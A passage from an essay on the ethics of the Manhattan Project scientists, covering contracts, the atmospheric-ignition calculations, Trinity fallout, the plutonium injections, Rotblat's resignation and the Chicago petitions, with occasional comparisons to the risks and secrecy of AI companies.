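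The senior scientists had more freedom. The Army wanted them in uniform too, but some refused, including Robert Bacher, who led the experimental physics division. Rabi and Meitner had been free to say no. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who led the work on explosives, argued unsuccessfully with Groves over the Army's treatment of the drafted men and then threatened to resign, which a draftee could not have done. The men with the most influence over the bomb at Los Alamos were also among the freest to leave, so "I was under orders" describes their position poorly.

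### Wages, fees and patents

The scientists worked for salaries under wartime pay rules. The Manhattan District History's *Personnel* lists the federal wage controls that applied to the project and the contracts under which companies built and ran its plants. Under the usual cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repaid a company's costs and added an agreed fee, so the company could not lose much and did not earn more if costs ran over.

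The chemical company DuPont took on the most difficult of these contracts. In the autumn of 1942 Groves asked it to design, build and run the reactors and separation plants that would make plutonium. DuPont's executives hesitated because the work went far beyond their experience and would use up scarce technical staff. Their engineers thought regular production in 1945 was possible only if every assumption held. Groves told the executives the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, and on 1 December he issued a letter of intent.

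DuPont agreed to a fee of one dollar above costs. Critics had called it a "merchant of death" for its sales of explosives in the First World War, and the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* attributes the company's refusal of profit to fear of hearing the charge again. Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* adds that DuPont joined for patriotic reasons. Both explanations can be true, and DuPont gave up the profit either way. The dollar was included "for purely legal reasons", according to an account in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* that is apparently from Groves's memoir. The government paid it late, as Time reported when DuPont agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb for another dollar.

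DuPont did set conditions, however. Its president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no patent rights and no place in the atomic weapons business after the war, but the company insisted on complete control of the plutonium work and wanted protection against losses and liabilities. Bush wrote to Roosevelt setting out how the United States would assume all responsibility for the unusual hazards, the president initialled his approval, and DuPont kept a copy. Legally, at least, responsibility moved to the top of the government. The promise may have been the only way to get a careful company to accept the contract, but it also gave DuPont less financial reason to worry about harm to others.

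Other contractors did make money. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that designed and built much of the Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee, had a fixed fee of $2.9 million under a revised contract of July 1944, according to a history note from Y-12 (2012), one of the plants there. The fee was a little over 0.8 percent of the contract's estimated construction cost of $346 million. The firm was entitled to an adjustment when the government enlarged the work, so it had some financial interest in a bigger project, but its fee did not depend on whether anyone used the bomb.

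The government also kept the rights to the project's inventions. According to the Manhattan District History's *Patents*, Roosevelt issued a directive to control the project through patents, and officials then added a clause to all later contracts that assigned rights to the government. They also began renegotiating older contracts to include similar terms. As a result, scientists at Los Alamos could not expect to start companies based on what they invented there.

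Enrico Fermi is a partial exception. In the 1930s he and his colleagues in Rome had patented a way of slowing neutrons, which turned out to be essential to most military and industrial uses of atomic energy. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) describes the dispute between Fermi and American officials over royalties for its use during and after the war. One of the most important physicists in the project therefore had a financial claim connected with its success. But the claim was for work he had done in peacetime, before anyone had discovered fission, and it is not evidence that he built a reactor for the royalties.

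If DuPont had taken an ordinary fee, its engineers would have built the same reactors for the same war, and it is hard to see why the fee would have made the work wrong. Profit matters mainly because it can distort judgement. Someone who will grow rich if a project continues has a reason to underestimate its dangers and overestimate how close the enemy is, whether or not he notices it. Fixed salaries and fees spared the people who built the bomb most of that temptation, whereas a founder or investor who owns part of an AI company gains when it grows. The physicists had other temptations that no contract could remove, including ambition and the pleasure of solving the problem.

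### What a government's decision can do

Suppose a shopkeeper catches a thief and locks him in a cellar for six months, the same sentence a court would have given him. The thief can't complain about the length of the sentence, but he can complain that a shopkeeper has no right to sentence anyone. The philosophers Avihay Dorfman, Alon Harel and Chiara Cordelli have defended versions of this objection in arguing against handing state functions to private bodies. On this view, decisions that bind or endanger everyone belong to institutions that act in everyone's name and must answer for what they do, so a private person who makes such a decision does wrong even if the decision is sound.

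Giving a country a weapon that can destroy a city looks like one of those decisions. If so, the imaginary private company that started building a bomb in 1942 would have acted wrongly, and the physicists who did the same work for the government would not have wronged anyone in that way. The refugees of 1939 and 1940 also acted well by this standard, because they left the decision to governments.

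The argument has two limits in the physicists' case. First, a public decision should not only be made by an official but also be open to challenge by people who can stop it, and the War Department went to some trouble to prevent that. Second, the president's authority came from Americans and extended only to them. He could decide how they would spend their money and who among them would build the weapon, but nobody in Hiroshima had elected him, so his authority did not justify killing people there. The justification had to come from the war and from what the bombing would prevent.

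On a rival view, authority never makes a wrongful project right. Only the German threat could have justified building the bomb, and the president's signature added nothing to that justification. If the threat did not justify it, the signature at most moved some of the blame from the people who did the work to the people who ordered it. The charter for the Nuremberg trials, which the United States and its allies signed two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, set a similar legal rule. A defendant who had acted on his government's orders was still responsible, but the judges could take the orders into account when deciding his punishment.

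The strongest evidence for the rival view is Germany's wartime uranium project. Werner Heisenberg also worked for his government, and nobody supposes that this would have made a German bomb acceptable. Scientists on both sides worked under state command, in a declared war and for public money, so the moral difference between the two projects lay in what each government stood for and what it was trying to prevent.

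But if only the danger from Germany counts, as the rival view holds, the private company of 1942 is as justified as the Army, which seems wrong. Defenders of that view can reply that a company acting alone would have been more likely to make a terrible mistake, because a government had spies in Europe, could compare the bomb with radar or more aircraft, and could halt the work if the danger passed. That reply explains a good deal, but not why even a well-informed company should have asked permission first.

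A more plausible position, drawing on both sides, is that a few very dangerous projects need both approval from a legitimate public body and a good reason. The physicists had the president's approval but only the appearance of approval from Congress.

### Advice on using the bomb

Truman set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the future and control of atomic energy. On 31 May the physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence attended one of its meetings with Stimson, Marshall, Groves and others. According to notes quoted by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick in *Foreword* (2021), Stimson told them that the project was more than a weapon and amounted to "a new relationship of man to the universe". In June the four reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The Franck group in Chicago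 had given the opposite advice. The government made the decision, and probably neither group could have overruled it.

This lack of control excuses some of the scientists more than others. If the choice belonged to the public's representatives, the physicists were right not to take it from them by, for instance, secretly sabotaging the weapon. They still owed the government honest advice, and they could stop helping if they thought the government was about to do something terrible. The four who advised in favour of military use share responsibility for that advice, even if Truman would have gone ahead without it, but a soldier who operated a punched-card machine does not.

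They had also built the bomb without securing any say over its use. DuPont had negotiated its fee, its control of the work and its protection from liability before it signed, and Kistiakowsky was ready to resign over how the Army treated his soldiers. The four advisers made no similar demand about targets or warnings. Such a demand would probably have achieved nothing by the summer of 1945, because the Army had nearly everything it needed from them. It would have carried far more weight in early 1943, when Oppenheimer was still trying to recruit people.

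## Risks to people who were not told, 1942–1945

The officials who ordered the atomic bomb answered, however imperfectly, to the American public, but nobody asked the people endangered by the work for their agreement. These included people living downwind of the first test and patients in hospital. For a short time in the summer of 1942, a few physicists feared that everyone on earth might be at risk. Critics often object that AI companies expose the public to danger without its agreement. The atomic scientists are a poor standard for judging the companies on this point, because their project did the same.

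### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 Oppenheimer brought a small group of theorists together at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. They were already thinking about a second, much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In that design the heat of an atomic explosion would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release more energy. Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the question caused "great excitement" and that Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility".

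Almost four-fifths of the air is nitrogen. Its nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so at ordinary temperatures they never get close enough to react. In very hot air, some would collide hard enough to fuse, and the energy released would heat the air around them. If that air reacted too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

But hot air also loses energy. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Unless fusion supplied energy faster than radiation carried it away, the air would cool and the reaction would die out.

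Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away telling Arthur Compton about it, and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He said he soon convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned. Teller later had Konopinski make a much fuller calculation at Los Alamos.

People usually cite the version in LA-602, a classified report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946. Wiescher and Langanke explain its method in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues estimated it from the size of the nuclei, which made fusion look more likely than it is. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that seemed possible and millions of times what an atom releases in ordinary burning. They divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain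 and called the result the safety factor. The reaction could spread only if this number fell below 1.

The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. According to the 1946 calculation, a bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to the dangerous temperature.

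The margin of 1.6 is the worst value, at a temperature no real bomb could produce, and it rests on assumptions that exaggerate the danger. It also leaves out a further loss, because in a large fireball the radiation would take still more energy from the electrons on its way out. The figure does not mean that a bomb 1.6 times as powerful would have set the air alight.

The lack of measurements was a more serious weakness. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted it and also left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way. Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reactions. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, said nobody directly told him why anyone wanted the data, for security reasons. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

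The Livermore weapons laboratory checked the question again in 1975 with modern computers. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, the laboratory's director, Batzel (1975), reported a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, nearly 19,000 times the energy of the first atomic test. Nitrogen in the simulation was set to react five times as readily as the size of its nuclei would suggest, but the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the explosion. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible".

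The physicists had none of this when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Even LA-602 came thirteen months later. They had Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's wartime calculations, which Bethe said had made the answer "absolutely clear" before the test. Teller was a little less certain. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was trying to show that the hydrogen bomb was safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier.

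### Compton's "three in a million"

Many accounts give the chance of ignition as three in a million. The number comes from Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer took a train from Berkeley to see him, and Compton drove him to a lake in Michigan where, according to Nautilus, they could talk in secret. Compton later recalled that they had agreed that more experiments were needed.

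In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *American Weekly* and reported him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In Kent's version (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, 2003), Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

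It is hard to see what calculation could have produced either number. Kent found nothing in LA-602 that resembles a probability or could be converted into one. Bethe offered several explanations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and had gone on worrying. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". These accounts are hard to reconcile, because if Compton made the figure up, Buck may have understood him correctly.

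Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity. That is plausible, although silence is weak evidence for an exact figure. At best, the number is the level of risk that one senior scientist, looking back, thought he would have tolerated, and it is not evidence of how likely ignition was.

Compton's statement is still interesting as a moral claim because it limits what fear of Germany could justify. He was right to treat the loss of the atmosphere as worse than a Nazi victory. A Nazi victory would have been terrible, but people might one day have recovered from it, and nobody would have recovered from losing the atmosphere.

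Compton's limit of three in a million is much harder to defend. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later. Kent compared the risk of catastrophe from physics experiments with the limits that governments already set for radiation. He concluded that, to be consistent with those limits, the chance of catastrophe could be no more than about one in a million billion per year. A war against Germany could justify accepting more risk than a peacetime experiment, but Compton gave no reason for setting the limit where he did. Musk's 20% estimate for an AI catastrophe is more than 60,000 times higher than Compton's limit.

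Any estimate of the chance of ignition also has to include the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. If their physics was right, the air could not burn. But suppose there was one chance in a thousand that they had overlooked something important, and one in a thousand that such an oversight would have made ignition possible. The overall chance would then be one in a million. Good physicists do make large mistakes, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940 when they estimated how much uranium a bomb needed. Exaggerating the danger at every step of a calculation protects against wrong measurements, but it helps much less if the calculation leaves out a whole process.

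### Who decided that the answer was good enough

There is little evidence that the scientists exploded the bomb believing it might kill everyone, though people sometimes tell the story that way. Bethe said the idea never occurred to him at the test, where he worried that a component he had helped design might not work. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant did think for an instant that it had caught fire, when the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

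The physicists also deserve credit for how they handled the question. They raised it themselves and told Compton at once, and Bethe did his first calculation three years before anyone had a bomb to test.

Most of the people who decided that the calculations were good enough had made them, and they wanted the bomb to work. The theorists at Berkeley knew of the question, as did Compton and some of the staff at Los Alamos. Conant, who belonged to the Top Policy Group, knew of it by the time of the test at the latest. There seems to be no evidence that anyone asked Roosevelt or Truman to decide whether the remaining doubt was acceptable. Asking either president would at least have put the decision before someone who was not building the bomb.

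Kent criticises this practice of letting whichever scientists a laboratory chooses to consult decide, by their personal standards, how much risk is acceptable. His main example is a particle collider rather than the bomb. He wants people to agree on a limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. Wartime secrecy ruled out a public debate, but the project could have sworn one or two outside physicists to secrecy and asked them to look for errors.

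Percy Bridgman, a specialist in high-pressure physics, made a similar complaint in March 1946, when the military was preparing to explode a bomb under water. He thought the explosion might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the argument for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe appeared "exceedingly weak". His fear was mistaken, but he was right that people need more than the builders' word before they accept a danger of that size.

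Even so, atmospheric ignition is the weakest part of the case against the atomic scientists. The test could not have ignited the air, and by 1945 they had good reasons to think so. If they did wrong on this point, it was by keeping the decision to themselves. The people living near the test site have a much stronger complaint.

### Fallout from the Trinity test

The project exploded its first bomb before dawn on 16 July 1945, in the desert of southern New Mexico, in a test code-named Trinity. The bomb stood on a steel tower about 30 metres high, close enough to the ground for the fireball to draw up large amounts of soil. The soil mixed with the radioactive remains of the bomb, and the wind carried the mixture over ranches and small towns, where it came down as fallout. Many families there collected rainwater in cisterns and drank milk from their own animals, so they could swallow radioactive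 material as well as breathe it in.

The Army knew beforehand that radioactive dust might fall where people lived. It had soldiers and trucks ready for an evacuation, and it sent monitors by road to follow the cloud. It had also prepared a false press statement that blamed the noise and light on an exploding ammunition store and said the Army might have to move a few civilians temporarily because of gas shells. The monitors found high levels of radiation in some inhabited places, but the Army evacuated nobody and told the residents nothing about the dust.

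Within days, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a larger site, preferably with nobody living within 150 miles, implying that the site they had just used was unsuitable. Scientists at Los Alamos were capable of asking whether such tests were feasible, given their possible effect on "American lives, well-being, and property". Reines reviewed the evidence to help answer that question in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*. The families downwind, who most needed that information, did not get it in 1945.

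Nobody measured how much radioactive material each resident near the Trinity site swallowed or inhaled, so any later estimate of doses and cancers is very uncertain. Because residents were not told about the contamination, they did not know to throw away affected milk and water, and they were left without the records they would need to show what had made them ill. The compensation programme that Congress created in 1990 for people downwind of American nuclear tests initially covered parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona but not the communities around Trinity.

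### The plutonium injections

Unlike the fallout from the test, the plutonium injections were deliberate. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and the civilian agency that replaced it injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body excretes the metal, so that they could estimate from a worker's urine how much he had absorbed. Thousands of people worked with or near plutonium, and protecting them was a worthwhile aim.

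The first patient injected with plutonium was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who was in hospital with broken bones after a car accident. Another was Albert Stevens, a house painter in California whose doctors thought he had stomach cancer. He actually had an ulcer, and he lived for another twenty years. In the 1990s a committee appointed by President Clinton examined the records. It found that the doctors had no reason to expect the injections to help the patients and that, with one possible exception, the doctors had not told the patients they were part of an experiment that was not expected to help them.

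Doctors gave these injections, and many physicists probably knew nothing about them, so it would be unfair to blame someone like Bethe for what happened to Cade. But anyone who defends the Manhattan Project as a whole by pointing to its public purpose and military discipline has to account for what the project did to these patients.

### Secrecy as a defence

Defenders of the project often argue that wartime secrecy made it impossible to ask for consent, because a warning that revealed the bomb might have helped an enemy and cost many lives. This defence works only if the warning would have given the secret away and an enemy could have used it. Even then, it explains why nobody asked but does not justify going ahead without consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission because the operation is for the patient's own good. Cade was conscious, and his injection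 gave him no medical benefit.

Secrecy is a reasonable excuse for not asking the public about the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but it does not explain why nobody asked the president, who already knew about the bomb.

The defence is strongest for the weeks before Trinity. Germany had surrendered, but the war with Japan continued, and a public announcement would have revealed to Japan that the United States was about to test an atomic bomb. The Army could still have evacuated the nearest families without revealing the test, by using its false story about gas shells as the reason. The families would not have given informed consent, but they would have been better off than if they had stayed under the fallout.

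An AI company that hides safety test results to protect its commercial position cannot use even this part of the defence. If publishing a result would be dangerous, for example because it would help someone carry out an attack, the company can show it to a regulator in confidence.

The reason for keeping the test secret lasted only about three weeks. Truman announced the bomb on 6 August, and within days the government published Smyth's report on the project and described the explosion in New Mexico. Officials could then have told ranchers which water and milk to avoid without revealing a secret. The warning would have come late, but some of the radioactive material was still there.

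Secrecy is an even weaker defence of the injections. A doctor could have told Cade, without mentioning plutonium or a bomb, that the injection was an experiment with a radioactive substance and would not help his broken bones. If that was too risky, the doctors could have looked for volunteers among scientists who already knew the secret. Fifteen of the 18 patients received their injections after Japan surrendered. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered his staff not to release documents about experiments on people if the documents might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

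## Staying after the German threat ended, and how the scientists were judged

Anyone who defended the atomic bomb as an answer to a German bomb needed to know whether Germany was building one, but for several years the Americans were guessing. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush to expect German atomic bombs in 1943 if the Germans knew what the Americans knew. Compton was assuming that German physicists were as able as his own and might have started sooner. He had no intelligence from Germany, and he asked for some.

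That same month, Germany decided against a large bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives several reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, a fear Teller also raised at Berkeley that summer.

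The Allies learned slowly that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were making no real progress, because British agents could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb required. In January 1944 General Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he would not treat that conclusion as final until somebody had explained Germany's stocks of ore and its scientists' early interest. In February Stimson told congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race, and by June he was describing the race to some of the same men in the past tense.

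Groves also had an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the mission's members moved with the advancing armies and captured most of the leading German scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of documents. After examining what the mission found at Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. He wanted further confirmation, and Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the following spring, when the Allies held the German laboratories and their staff.

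Suspicion had been enough to start the American project, but Groves demanded near-certainty before he would dismiss the German threat. This made some sense, because if the Allies had stopped and Germany had then produced a bomb, they might have lost the war, whereas building a deterrent against a bomb that did not exist would only have wasted money and talent. But nobody can prove that a hidden factory does not exist, so a rule like Groves's could keep a project going indefinitely. In the spring of 1945 he finally had his proof, but the work continued at full speed, no longer driven by fear of Germany.

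According to Truthout's retelling of a story from Goudsmit's memoir, he told a major on Groves's staff early in 1945 that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major replied, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it."

### Rotblat's departure

Officials did not share the Alsos findings with the scientists at Los Alamos, but most of the scientists came to understand that Germany was out of the race. Joseph Rotblat had suspected this since he arrived in January 1944. He saw how much the Americans were spending and how far they still were from a bomb, and doubted that Germany could do the same work with fewer resources while fighting for its survival.

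That March, Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was living with James Chadwick's family, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled feeling "deeply the sense of betrayal of an ally", since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words, and in 1989 he remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project, a much weaker claim. Rotblat was also talking to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to discuss the arms race he expected between East and West.

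These conversations made Rotblat unhappy, but he later told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that he left because Chadwick told him the Germans were not working on a bomb, not because of Groves's remark. The magazine traces Chadwick's news to the discoveries at Strasbourg. In a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rotblat said he heard the news in October 1944, before those discoveries, and he stood by the date when Sherwin questioned it. He may well have been right, because Chadwick led the British mission and British intelligence had concluded a year earlier that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

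When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the head of security produced a thick file of allegations that he was a spy. He was allegedly planning to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had given dates for conversations that he could show never took place, and the security chief conceded that the file was worthless.

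He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. This was partly true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had vanished on the train to New York, and he never recovered it.

Other accounts describe harsher terms. According to the New York Review, security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who wrote that officials threatened to deport Rotblat because they feared others would follow his example. Rotblat mentioned neither threat in his essay, though the spy file on him was probably enough to keep him quiet.

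Requiring Rotblat to keep his reasons for leaving secret did more harm than losing one physicist. He had realized that the project's original justification was gone, and his colleagues were the people who most needed to know this. Germany would have gained nothing if he had told them at Los Alamos why he was resigning.

Rotblat could also leave more easily than many others. He belonged to the British mission, so he did not legally need Oppenheimer's permission, and he had refused British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland after the war. He also felt a special responsibility because he had proposed the work at Liverpool himself. The senior American professors were nearly as free to leave, but none of them resigned on these grounds.

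### Why the others stayed

Rotblat often talked with colleagues about their motives, both before he decided to leave and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that protesting alone would damage their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work. That is a severe judgement to base on conversations. In a later article, *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), Rotblat put more weight on inertia, saying that the scientists had gone so far that they were eager to finish.

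Oppenheimer gave much the same explanation when he said that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it. Scientific American disputes his remark by pointing to Meitner and Rotblat. Curiosity, inertia and ambition help explain why people stayed, and may soften our judgement of a tired man of 28, but they cannot justify finishing a weapon. The hope of ending the war could justify it, and so perhaps could an argument that Oppenheimer made to Robert Wilson and his friends early in 1945.

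Wilson had been a pacifist before the war, and at Los Alamos he became head of the research division. In *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson (1982) described putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb). Oppenheimer warned him that security officers would make trouble. Wilson answered that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people gathered in the cyclotron building and argued about why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

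Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He said delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and asked whether it would be good for them to do so without knowing that atomic bombs existed. Wilson's group agreed that it would be bad. They reasoned that if the Americans could build a bomb then anyone could, and that nations that did not know this could not make a lasting peace. They also suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had already demonstrated it dramatically. They left agreeing that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

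Unlike the other reasons for staying, this reason did not depend on a German bomb or a war with Japan. It addressed a real danger, since a weapon that one country held in secret would have been very hard to bring under international control. But it was a reason to make the bomb known, which did not require dropping it on a city. Wilson wanted a demonstration in an uninhabited place and often argued about this with Oppenheimer. In June, Oppenheimer joined the other three scientific advisers in supporting direct military use.

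The argument also depended on finishing the bomb before the United Nations was founded. The conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test. They had founded the organization before the bomb was public knowledge, which the meeting had thought would be harmful, and finishing the bomb could no longer prevent that. Work at Los Alamos continued. One could still argue that the public needed to know about the bomb before governments settled how to control it, but that was a less specific reason than the one that had persuaded Wilson.

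Wilson came to think he should have left. Twenty-five years later, in *The Conscience of a Physicist*, Wilson (1970) wondered why Germany's defeat had not made him re-examine his part in the work. "The thought never occurred to me," he wrote in a passage that Truthout quotes, and as far as he knew, none of his friends raised it either. He added, "I regret now that I did not do so." He did not know that Rotblat had left the project.

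This is hard to reconcile with his memory of calling a meeting on that subject. Perhaps Wilson and his friends discussed and settled the question while Germany was still fighting, and did not reopen it when Germany surrendered in May, after which, he recalled, nobody slowed down. If so, holding an honest discussion a few months too early made it easier for them not to reconsider after the surrender.

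### Protest in Chicago

The organised dissent of 1945 came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. James Franck, a physicist who had left Germany, chaired a committee there whose leading members included Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch wrote most of its report, which the committee sent to Stimson in June. The committee asked the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for a demonstration and for international control of atomic energy. Rotblat considered this the first time scientists had expressed a collective opinion on the political and ethical consequences of their discovery.

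Szilard then appealed directly to the president in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), the final version of which is dated 17 July. He wrote that the signers had until recently feared that the United States might suffer atomic attack and that its only defence might be to reply in kind. With Germany defeated, "this danger is averted". The signers held that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified, at least until the United States had published its terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. If Japan refused, the United States might in certain circumstances be forced to use the bomb, but the president should first weigh the moral responsibilities involved. The first nation to use the bomb might have to answer for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

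The list published with the text of Szilard's petition has 70 names, including his own, although another copy of the petition gives 68 signers. Eugene Wigner, who had helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt in 1939, signed it, and so did an assistant director of the laboratory. Many of the others were junior chemists, research assistants and biologists. Two were soldiers in the Army's Special Engineer Detachment. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the names, thinks these lists were probably meant for reprisals.

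Szilard had sent an earlier draft to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that many people condemned Germans who had not protested against Nazi crimes. He thought scientists who kept silent about the bomb would have less excuse. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, between 65 and 150 people signed one draft or another. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Belfield blames Secretary of State James Byrnes for keeping it from Truman.

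Compton wanted to know how common such views were. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported to him on a secret ballot in July, in which 150 people voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. Each voter chose the course closest to his or her own view:

| Course of action | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring a prompt surrender with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
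| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

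Either side could quote these figures. About 83 percent wanted some kind of demonstration before, or instead of, full military use, but about 87 percent chose a course that allowed eventual full use. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It might mean a bomb over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people, and Daniels did not record which the voters had in mind.

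Hardly any of this dissent was about whether to keep building the bomb. Franck's committee and Szilard's signers argued over its use, and the voters chose among five options for using, showing or keeping secret a finished weapon. This was partly because the bomb was almost ready by June, and one laboratory's refusal would not have stopped it. But the petitioners recognised, more clearly than Groves or Oppenheimer, that Germany's defeat had removed the original reason for the bomb and that using it on Japan needed a new one.

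### Verdicts on joining

Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, judges the scientists' conduct separately from its results. He calls them "very good people, heroes even", and thinks they were arguably right, on the evidence they had, to join a project meant to deter Hitler. Yet he considers the race a mistake, because Germany was not racing. He thinks their work mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier, perhaps by a decade. The United States might not have spent so heavily on a bomb in peacetime, and the Soviets caught up in four years only because they had stolen so much from the Manhattan Project. If the first bomb had appeared after Stalin died in 1953, governments might have found it easier to agree on controls.

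The decade is, as Belfield acknowledges, a guess. Even if he is right, Einstein and Szilard could not have known in 1939 that Germany would give up, or that Stalin would die when he did. But Belfield can fairly ask whether the scientists and their governments tried hard enough to find out. Compton was urging an all-out effort in 1942 without any intelligence to support it, at almost the moment when good intelligence would have mattered most.

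In the discussion below Belfield's essay, a reader named Christian objected that it was right to build the bomb under uncertainty, because a murderous regime might have got it first. Belfield agreed that what people did between 1939 and 1942 was defensible, but he was more interested in how little changed when they learned the truth about the German threat in 1944.

Belfield found the same thing in a second case. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States rushed to build its own. A 1961 estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles, but the American build-up did not slow. Another reader, Stefan, pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited him and said little about the opposite error of underestimating a rival, as when Americans believed the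 Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he was telling a cautionary tale and had not tried to establish how often people imagine races, which two cases could not show.

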